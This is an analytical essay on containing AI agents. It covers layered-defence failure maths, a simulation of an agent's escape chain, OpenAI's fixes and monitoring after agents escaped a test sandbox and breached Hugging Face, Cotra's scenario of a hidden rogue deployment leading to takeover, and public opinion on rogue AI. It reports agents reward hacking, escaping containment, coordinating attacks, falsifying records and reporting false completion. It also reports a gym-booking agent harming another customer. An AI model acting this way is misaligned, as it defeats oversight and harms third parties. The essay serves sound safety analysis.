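Suppose three layers of containment fail independently, each in 1% of runs. All three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of runs, or one in a million. Now add a weakness that defeats all three at once in 0.5% of runs, such as a shared service that controls every layer. The chance of joint failure rises to just over 0.5%, about 5,000 times higher. Safety engineers call the failure of several layers from one shared weakness a *common-cause failure*.

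| Layers | Shared weakness | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Four | None | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Four | 0.5%, affecting all four | 1 in 200 |
| Three | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |

Three layers of containment might each fail 1% of the time, with a shared weakness causing about half of each layer's failures. Testing one layer at a time could miss the shared weakness completely, because each layer would have the same 1% failure rate if the layers were independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness makes almost no difference to how often all the layers fail together, while removing nine-tenths of the shared weakness makes joint failure about ten times rarer.

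The chance of a breach also grows with the number of runs. Across 20,000 runs, there is about a 2% chance that three independent layers all fail in the same run even once. With the shared weakness, agents would get through in about 100 of them. Both figures assume that runs don't affect each other, but in July one agent's discovery could help all the others.

The package service was a common cause in this sense because flaws in it undermined the network limits, the credentials and the separation between agents.

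A single mistake can also defeat both a technical barrier and the model's own judgment. In Anthropic's security tests, a misconfiguration left the internet connection open, although the agents had been told they had no access. This false information gave Mythos 5 a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise, and Lemieux and Abouzeid note that its reasoning repeatedly described the exercise as a simulation. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorised, another of its models, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often.

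Decisions about how to run a test can have the same effect. In July, for example, OpenAI ran a test without its product safeguards and relied on isolation alone.

OpenAI now says that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls. Independence is hard to achieve because separate barriers may contain the same component. While testing its defences in the autumn, the company found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) lists several popular web programs that the flaw could affect. Two barriers from different suppliers could both include such a tool, and the same engineer could misconfigure both.

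### A simulation of five stages

Ozer and colleagues modelled how an agent's shortcut could lead to harm outside the company. They used a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities and counts the outcomes. In the model, an incident happens only if an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act and avoids detection until it has affected someone outside the company.

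Each run starts with random values between 0 and 1 for the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task and the strength of four controls: isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation. Weak controls average about 0.29 and strong ones about 0.8. Formulas then turn these values into a probability for each stage. For escape, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

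Isolation weakness is 1 minus isolation strength. With the average capability of 0.625 and an average weak control, x is about 0.11 and the chance of escape is 53%. Putting average values into all five formulas gives the following probabilities.

| Stage | All controls weak | All controls strong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a forbidden shortcut | 36% | 36% |
| Escapes containment | 53% | 35% |
| Gains usable access | 46% | 25% |
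| Keeps the access long enough | 32% | 21% |
| Avoids detection | 75% | 33% |
| All five | 2.1% | 0.23% |

The chance of a complete chain falls by almost 90% because the reductions at each stage multiply, though no single stage becomes less likely by as much as 60%. The simulated rates are slightly higher because a highly capable agent does better at four stages at once. In 100,000 runs for each set-up, incidents occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong isolation only, 1.1% with strong monitoring only and 0.3% with all four controls strong.

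Ozer and colleagues chose the formulas and ranges by judgment and present these percentages only as comparisons within the model, not as estimates of how often real agents cause harm. They repeated the comparison 300 times, randomly changing every number in the formulas by up to 25%. Strong controls of every kind gave the lowest rate each time, reducing it by 74% to 98%.

That check provides less support than it seems to, because a stronger control always lowers the risk in the formulas. A change of 25% can't reverse that, so using all four controls was bound to look best. Monitoring also beat isolation partly because it appears in two of the five formulas and isolation in only one.

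The simulation is most likely to mislead about failures that share a cause. It draws the strength of each control separately, but Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together. If such a mistake let agents straight through in 0.5% of runs, the rate with strong controls would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The simulation is more useful for showing that a defender has several chances to break the chain than for choosing which control to buy.

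### Duties for everyone who can intervene

Different organisations control different links in this chain. Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University use a theory from criminology to assign duties to these organisations. In this theory, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody capable of preventing the crime is present. The theory is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on the offender's motives. The table summarises the main duties.

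| Party | What it controls | Preventive duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, scoring and its own test environments | Set feasible tasks, check how agents solve them, monitor runs, stop dangerous ones |
| Test partner | An environment in which it tests someone else's model | Verify isolation, state which systems are in scope, watch tests as they run |
| Operator | An agent in use | Limit permissions, give clear instructions, supervise |
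| Platform | A website, software library or hosting service that agents may reach | Check accounts, restrict outgoing connections, escalate alerts |

In most of the cases they examine, Lemieux and Abouzeid give the developer the main responsibility. They give the agent none, because it controls none of the conditions that produced its behaviour. The developer therefore has the duty to train the agent to behave better. They also separate the duty to prevent harm from blame and legal liability. A platform might have been able to stop an attack easily without being at fault for it, just as a householder is not at fault for a burglary that a better lock would have prevented.

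As one preventive measure, Lemieux and Abouzeid propose giving agents a permitted way to stop, which the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks did not offer. They recommend setting feasible tasks, or else rewarding agents for recognising that a task is broken.

Such a reward could work before the agent reaches any other barrier. When OpenAI's agent failed to find earnings data for a US county, it started looking for exposed login details. Lemieux and Abouzeid identify the moment between these two steps as the easiest point to intervene. An agent that reports failure then does not go on to test the firewall.

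A permitted exit won't prevent every breach. Some AISI agents went out of scope even when their instructions were correct and the task had a proper solution. Blocking one route may also lead agents to another, as when agents rebuilt their message board within days of OpenAI erasing it. Lemieux and Abouzeid want developers to check where the behaviour has moved after each repair. They test whether ideas from criminology plausibly fit the incidents, but don't measure how much harm any of these duties would prevent.

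### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's August plan addresses most of the failures in this chain. According to the OpenAI report, higher-risk code must run inside virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents share, and adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools.

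Two of the changes concern behaviour under pressure. New scoring programs reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which is the way out that Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

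In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that attempts to compromise infrastructure fell a hundredfold when it used its products' standing instructions and software. If the result holds, that would be a large effect for an easy measure. Testing a model's full hacking ability may require turning off the hacking filters, but it isn't obvious that it also requires leaving out instructions to stay within bounds.

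The finding is hard to interpret precisely. OpenAI writes that the rate "can drop" by this much, so the typical reduction is unclear. It names ChatGPT's software in one passage and the software of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The instructions and the software also changed together, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the rate.

Unlike a firewall, instructions work only if the model follows them. In July, one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such messages.

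### Changes and checks since October

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after the pause that followed the September incident. Diario TI reports that this training and most tests now run without live internet access. Agents practise searching and browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages and can contact only authorised agents. The environment still has some outside connections that staff need to run and monitor the experiments, so indirect access remains possible in principle.

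Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the agents found, among other flaws, ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The company says it fixed the flaws they found, but the exercise showed that agents could defeat barriers OpenAI had already strengthened.

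In late October, OpenAI described its expanded monitoring, in which a simple classifier first screens signals inside the model and a second AI model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, 2026). If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Training runs for the most advanced models skip the initial screening. Business Today adds that the system alerts people when it finds evidence of a problem that may need intervention.

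When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even with a delay as long as the one in September, staff could have stopped the run more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from July, so the replay tested them on a familiar case. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

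Outside checks have been more limited. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. According to The Indian Express, they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

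OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published on 16 November, announced longer assessments by METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. So in mid-November, most of the evidence that the rebuilt containment works still came from OpenAI.

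### Can containment keep up?

Eric Brandwine, an Amazon engineer quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* (2026), argues that a goal-seeking AI system will take whatever path achieves its objective. He concludes that security boundaries must be in the infrastructure, where the agent's reasoning can't override them. This approach doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. If an agent can't reach a database, the data is safe from it whether the agent is reward hacking, confused or following a planted instruction. Engineers can also test a barrier by attacking it. Testing a model's behaviour is less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does elsewhere.

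Bostrom and others have long recommended containment only as a supplement to alignment, the work of making the system's own aims acceptable. They argue that a more capable agent is better at finding flaws, and that it needs only one route out while the defender has to close them all. The July incident supports this concern, since the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

Defenders will have more capable models too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and believes this will let its safeguards keep pace with capability. Defenders also have an advantage because they can read their own code, attack a copy as often as they like and repair it before a new model arrives. But this defence is weak if the defending model isn't independent of the model it guards. If both come from the same developer, they may overlook the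 same flaw or share habits such as helping other agents, and the defence could then fail for the same reason as the system it protects.

As agents become more useful, containing them also means giving up more of what they can do. A model in training can practise on stored web pages, but customers want agents that read live websites, send messages and pay bills. If an agent has permission to make payments, containment won't stop it from paying the wrong person unless someone checks each payment. Preventing harm in ordinary use therefore depends heavily on whether the agent does what its user wants.

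Alignment can't yet replace containment either. Some agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the July attack even though the model had been through OpenAI's training for release. Developers need somewhere safe to discover such failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) combines the two approaches, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using a model, and further protections when customers do. The case for strict containment is strongest during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training and can do much of its work offline.

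## Whether these incidents point towards catastrophe

The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 copied private code, used stolen logins and opened files they had no right to see. This was real harm, but people regained control of the affected systems. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe for their expert panel as something like a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Incidents like these would reach that scale only if several further conditions were met, and the evidence is much better for some of those conditions than for others.

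### Five conditions

Suppose that a group of agents causes a catastrophe by taking control of something people depend on. The agents must be capable enough (C), gain access to critical systems or resources (A), persist after people discover them (P) and act at scale (S). People must then fail to recover (F). The probability of the whole chain is

Pr(C) × Pr(A given C) × Pr(P given C and A) × Pr(S given C, A and P) × Pr(F given all four)

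A single advance in capability can make all five conditions for catastrophe more likely, because a more capable agent is also better at gaining access, surviving a clean-up and misleading investigators. Multiplying separate estimates of the five conditions can therefore understate the risk.

The best evidence on capability is the July attack, in which agents found unknown software flaws and took over groups of Hugging Face's servers in hours. Then, between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers at OpenAI, according to the company's report, as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, found the methods unremarkable and compared them to what a normal human hacker would have done, in UALR Public Radio's *AI executive calls OpenAI hacking event a wake-up call for the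 industry* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in February, before the summer's incidents, that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The incidents provide less evidence that agents can gain access to critical resources. The OpenAI cluster counts as one if the danger starts inside an AI company, because such computers run and train models. Outside the companies, agents mostly reached code, datasets and statistics. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets and verified that its software supply chain was clean. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal did not extend to the systems behind Medicare.

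The worrying ability for persistence is *self-replication*, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that training produces) to another computer and runs there without permission. AISI tested the component skills in 2025 with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Models could start cloud computers, write self-spreading programs, and copy weights past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would keep running, and AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is a better guide to which steps are hard than to what agents can do now.

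The July agents persisted in a milder way. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's description of a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 of its servers. The company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. But programs that restart themselves on a victim's servers are easier to stop than a copied model, because OpenAI could still switch off the model directing them. Patel has also written that public evidence doesn't exclude a hidden deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, or even stolen weights. He doubts that either happened, because he thinks the effects would be impossible to miss by now.

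About 700 agents took part in the attack, which is evidence that agents can act at scale. However, they were spending OpenAI's money. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that an incident like this costs millions, which only a few companies or states can afford. Each agent also had a fixed budget. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, told Patel that agents in the period the investigators studied did not appear to have permission to start new agents. The agents that controlled the cluster on 19 July may have had that permission.

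So far, people have recovered from these incidents. Hugging Face rebuilt its systems, and OpenAI stopped the runs once it understood what the agents were doing. But OpenAI missed the attack for a week, and the agents were trying to falsify records that investigators would later need.

### Cotra's warning

In a post quoted by Platformer, Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing the agents' behaviour, not estimating the probability of a takeover. Her comparison covered how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-running their forbidden goals were, and how much they deceived. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents could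 be motivated to maintain a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on the company's computers without its knowledge.

An agent stuck on an impossible task has a reason to want a hidden group of agents working on its behalf. The July agents had to ration their budgets and persuade others to risk their own runs for an experiment. A hidden group without those limits could work on cheating full-time. This is the instrumental-goal argument with a test score as the goal, and Cotra sees signs of such a motive in the agents' interest in shared infrastructure.

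She describes how this could lead to catastrophe through the AI company. It might start with a hundred to ten thousand hidden agents using a small share of the company's computing power. Whenever the company trained a new model, the group could recruit it, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal. Meanwhile, staff would hand more and more research to AI systems, including checking other AI systems. The group could gradually gain control of the company's operations and the development of later models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models, which would give the group access to physical force.

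Cotra expects the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step, setting up a hidden deployment, within about six months of her August post, or by around February 2027. She told Patel that this was quite likely unless security at the companies improved dramatically. The forecast doesn't cover whether agents will use this ability or whether a takeover will follow by that date.

She also fears that later warnings will be harder to see. The July agents worked hard to fool an automated scorer but barely tried to hide from people. Those that took over the cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that security staff noticed and quickly shut them down. Cotra calls their indifference to humans the most comforting aspect of the case, but thinks it may be fragile. The agents took their research plans from a paper that described an automated check. If the paper had described human reviewers, the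 agents might have read staff messages and avoided attention.

There is a little evidence for the most important step in Cotra's argument. When one agent submitted malicious code to a Hugging Face repository, it wrote the accompanying message to look harmless to a human reader. But it didn't think even a step or two further ahead about what people would do. The step remains a plausible guess because nobody has rerun the test with a description that mentions human reviewers, and OpenAI has closed off access to the main model.

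The later steps are even weaker. A group set up to help with a test would have to outlast the test and begin to value its own survival. Cotra suggests that competition among hidden agents could produce this change, because groups that perpetuate themselves are the ones that remain. There is no sign of this process in the July records, and it would take far longer than the few days the agents had.

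### A test score is a small ambition

Several critics reply that the agents were only trying to pass the test. Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argues that they were doing what hacking systems are built to do, using the kind of quirky plan language models often produce. He wrote before the August reports and assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers, but most were trying to learn about the scorer. Their instructions also prohibited the methods they used. His main objection still holds despite both points, because fooling a scorer is a way to pass a test.

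Asked on PBS about Cotra's "50%" line, Khlaaf said she completely disagreed. In her view, OpenAI trained the models to collaborate and to attack computer systems, and the talk of sacrifice may imitate hackers' message boards from the early 2000s. She also argues that the investigators read too much into the agents' messages and reasoning, and should have said that the evidence was insufficient.

An agent that cares only about its current score lacks some of the motives in Cotra's story. It doesn't care what happens after it submits its answer, and it has no obvious reason to sabotage research that would make later models safer. It is also less likely to hide what it did once the test is over, so people should get more warnings. This lowers the risk of a takeover in which the agent waits for its chance, but it gives less protection against a very capable agent whose surest way to get a high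 score is to control whoever awards it.

### Safeguards that people removed

Other critics attribute the incidents to OpenAI's decisions. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, rejects the story of scheming agents and points to a model trained for unusual persistence and run without cyber safeguards. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by Governance Intelligence, says that switching off safeguards is "a human decision". Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

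This explains well why the attempt succeeded, but it is less reassuring about Cotra's path, which begins in a company's own research, where such safeguards are often missing. A company that goes ahead despite warnings because it wants to catch up with a rival may do so again with a more capable model. Cotra also disputes that the hacking task was the main trigger, because an OpenAI agent given an impossible biology task had also broken out.

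Other developers' models also try to cheat. Platformer reports that every model in a recent AISI study of cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that no lab has a robust solution.

### An attack that ended

People stopped the attack, which counts against a catastrophe but is weaker evidence than it first appears. The main coordinating agents stopped on 12 July for unexplained reasons, so defenders can't take all the credit, and detection on 19 July depended on the agents' activity being conspicuous. However, taking over more systems tends to make agents easier to notice, as when their traffic crashed the package service a week before the attack. On Cotra's path, an agent has to remain unnoticed for months, and a single alert can start an investigation.

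In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar says the incident was more a systems problem than an alignment problem and is best described in the dry style of a crash report. If he is right, ordinary security work can fix most of the problem. Newport adds that defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find weaknesses. Wolf's comparison with a human hacker supports both, because companies already know how to defend against human hackers. Khlaaf says OpenAI effectively concedes in its report that basic precautions would have caught the agents.

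Better security would probably have stopped this attack, but it's less clear whether security can keep up with agents that training keeps pushing towards cheating. The four-part plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers alignment as well as containment, monitoring and incident response.

Cotra gave Patel an example of how a sensible fix can go wrong. Suppose 100 training runs earn a high score by cheating and a monitor catches 90. If the developer deletes those 90 and continues training, the ten it missed are still rewarded, so training favours cheating that the monitor can't detect. She would rather remove the tasks that reward cheating, and perhaps return to a version of the model from before it learned to cheat. This hypothesis about training is, as she says, still an open scientific question.

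### Many modest errors

Khlaaf thinks a catastrophe is possible. She has audited nuclear plants and points out that the runaway reaction at Chernobyl didn't require a superintelligent reactor. On PBS, she said people could build AI with similarly catastrophic effects through negligence. Her example suggests another path to catastrophe, in which no agent tries to gain lasting control.

A small case from everyday use shows how a catastrophe could begin. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user to third. He told it at once to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the other customer's place. This harm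 required only a weak check in the gym's software and an agent with too little regard for other customers.

Suppose many such agents act on one another's results. A supplier's agent records a delivery that never arrived, so a hospital's ordering agent cancels the next one, and a scheduling agent books operations that need the missing stock. Each agent is doing its own job, and none needs a long-term plan. False reports make such chains easier to start, and Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the reports.

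Whether an error dies out depends on *R*, the average number of further errors each error causes. If *R* is below 1 and stays the same at every step, one initial error leads on average to 1 / (1 − *R*) errors in total, counting the first.

| Further errors caused by each error (*R*) | Average total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit until the errors run out of connected systems or someone intervenes |

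These values are invented, but they show why a long record of small incidents can mislead. If companies connect more agents and remove pauses for human review, *R* can rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the average failure five times larger even though each agent is as reliable as before. Using agents built on the same model makes this worse because they may all accept the same wrong figure, whereas a differently trained system might question it.

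The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures of this general kind *normal accidents*. They occur in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, when several faults interact in ways that operators can't understand at the time. DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026) applies the idea to security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. These teams already fit Perrow's description, and companies are now adding agents to them. An error there could make errors elsewhere harder to notice and repair.

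The five conditions look different on this path. Companies themselves supply the access and scale by deploying agents widely. A faulty system can persist without hiding or copying itself, because people may keep it running if they have no other way to deliver medicines or electricity. Recovery remains the main protection, and it fails if staff have lost the records or skills needed to work without the agents.

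There is little evidence that this kind of harm could reach a catastrophic scale. Lost data was the most common real-world harm in the incidents Wang and colleagues collected. The July attack went further, reaching a second company. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Huggingface*, was most concerned that a third party became the victim. But those agents were looking for a way out, so the attack tells us little about how accidental errors would spread. No documented agent failure has spread through hospitals, power companies or banks, as a catastrophe of this kind would require. A costly disruption is easier to imagine than a million deaths. Deaths on that scale would probably require agents to control essential services with no manual fallback.

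The two paths could also combine. Cotra thinks the ordinary sloppiness of AI systems would help a hidden group avoid detection. If an agent analysing an incident leaves out the most alarming evidence, an investigator will probably assume the omission was a mistake.

### What would change the estimate

| Condition | Observations that would raise the estimate | Observations that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
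| Capability | An agent copies itself and keeps running against realistic defences | New models repeatedly fail at this with large budgets and outside testers |
| Access | Agents enter systems that control training, payments or essential services without permission | Outside teams can't reach those systems even with the strongest models |
| Persistence | A hidden deployment survives a clean-up | A full outside investigation of 13–19 July finds no surviving agents or stolen weights |
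| Scale | Agents start further agents without permission, or one error spreads across many organisations | Errors in connected systems regularly stop at the first organisation |
| Recovery | Altered records prevent investigators from reconstructing events | Staff find planted faults quickly and restore services without the agents |

Cotra's path depends partly on whether agents start trying as hard to deceive people as they tried to deceive the scorer. OpenAI could test this by letting outside researchers run the closed model in a secure copy of the July environment, changing only who the agents think will check their work. A second version with solvable tasks would show how much of the behaviour came from tasks the agents couldn't complete. If agents with solvable tasks stayed within bounds, and those with impossible tasks never hid what they did from human reviewers, there would be much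 less reason to expect a patient takeover.

A year without public incidents would be less informative. It would be reassuring about errors that spread between companies, since widespread failures are hard to miss. But a successful hidden deployment would also produce no public incident, so such a year would lower the estimated risk from hidden deployments only if outsiders had searched the companies' systems and had good reason to trust the records.

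## How films and news shape what the public believes about rogue AI

Far more people have seen a film in which a computer turns on its makers than have read a technical report about an AI agent that went wrong. Critics say such films teach people to fear conscious, hostile machines and to overlook agents that do damage during routine work, such as filling in a spreadsheet. The films' popularity doesn't show whether the critics are right. Millions of people have watched *The Terminator*, but someone who calls a new AI system "Skynet" may have learned the fear from the film or may only be using its name for a fear they already had. To find out whether stories shape beliefs, researchers need to know what the stories depict and what people believe, and then test whether exposure to a story changes those beliefs.

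### What makes film machines dangerous

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew. HAL has orders to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), HAL's designer blames these orders, which conflicted with HAL's basic function of processing information without distorting or concealing it. The first film also shows a more immediate cause, since HAL starts killing after it learns that the astronauts may disconnect it. It tells one of them that the mission is too important to let them jeopardise it. Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal for HAL, as it would be for Bostrom's paperclip machine.

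In the *Terminator* films, the military computer network Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its panicked operators try to switch it off. The films don't suggest that it protects itself in order to carry out the defence work it was built for. A viewer who took this plot literally might conclude that a machine becomes dangerous only when it becomes conscious.

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute Brookings, uses HAL to stand for obedience and Skynet for rebellion. It argues that both machines have badly constrained objectives, that the debate about consciousness distracts from this, and that the most dangerous AI is one that "obeys too well". That description fits the agent that merges a father's and a son's customer records because someone told it to remove duplicates. It fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July less well,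 because they went against their instructions. HAL is more like those agents than the word "obedience" suggests, because it also pursues one part of its job at the expense of another, looking after the crew.

Brookings lists real cases that it considers similar, including a stock market crash involving high-speed trading programs and YouTube's promotion of controversial videos. It also mentions military simulations in which drones disable communication links that get in the way of their mission. The drone example closely resembles a story a US Air Force colonel told in 2023. He later said he had misspoken and it was only a thought experiment. If that story is the source, Brookings has listed a hypothetical case as a real one.

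In some later films, the danger comes from a machine's instructions or from the people who control it. In *M3GAN* (2022), an engineer tells a robot doll to protect her niece from physical and emotional harm, and the doll begins to kill. This is a violent case of specification gaming. Brookings describes *Companion* (2025), about a robot girlfriend, as a film in which a machine interprets its role in disturbing ways. But much of the plot depends on an owner who changes the robot's settings to use it in a crime, so the film is at least as much about human misuse. In the original *RoboCop* (1987), the company that builds a cyborg policeman secretly adds a rule that stops him from acting against its executives.

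Some of these plots therefore explain the real problem well, but they can still encourage viewers to credit the machine with feelings. Most of the machines talk like people, and several look like them. Even HAL tells the astronaut disconnecting it that it is afraid. Thrillers also seldom depend on an untested backup or a login that gives too much access, although these often determine how much damage a real agent does.

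### What studies of the stories have found

In 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on AI narratives. It concluded that popular English-language portrayals of AI tend towards exaggerated hope or fear and usually give it a body, often a human-looking one. The report warned that such portrayals could misdirect public debate.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made similar complaints. One said that a main Hollywood plot is the Pinocchio story, citing Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android who wants to be more human. Another said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk. These experts know the technology, but they were giving their impressions and had not counted films.

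*WHO and artificial intelligence* uses Bory and colleagues' distinction between "strong" and "weak" narratives about AI. Strong narratives portray AI as having human-like faculties, consciousness or superintelligence, or as a force that will transform the world, while weak ones describe specific uses. According to the paper, academic writing and public debate mostly repeat strong narratives.

The distinction is too coarse for stories about agents. A report that agents broke into a company while taking a test describes both a specific use and a loss of human control, so it could go in either category. The "strong" category also groups conscious machines with unconscious ones that pursue a bad objective, a difference critics accuse films of blurring. A better analysis would record separately whether each story describes the machine as aware or malicious, whether it explains the task, and whether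 it mentions a missing safeguard.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist news coverage of AI often matches themes of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Counting headlines can show what readers were likely to come across, but it doesn't measure what they believed, because people may skip, disbelieve or forget a story.

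### Polls before and after July 2026

Pollsters have asked about the worst outcomes of AI in very different ways. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports on a question about concern over "AI dominating humans". Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports how many American voters consider extinction likely. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll that offered several levels of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

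| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | 69% at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | 27% think extinction because of AI is likely |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
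| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned about human survival |

The rows don't show a trend, because each poll asked a different question. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire, so the 27% and the 73% could describe the same public.

Answers to a question that pollsters repeat in the same words are better evidence of change. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. However, the August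 poll also came after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If its sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

Worry about extinction has grown over a longer period. YouGov had already found that the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Films are a poor explanation for this split, since both groups can watch the same ones. They may follow different news or take their cues from different politicians.

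The size of the political divide also depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. But The Blaze reports that in the Politico poll, 17% on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

These polls can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face incident. By mid-September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger of extinction, and several AI companies had called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news about those calls. To separate the incident's effect from that of later events, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question immediately before and after 21 July.

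### What people fear most

Two polls found more concern about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, which suggests that films have not convinced most people that the main danger is a machine rebellion. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a poll of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

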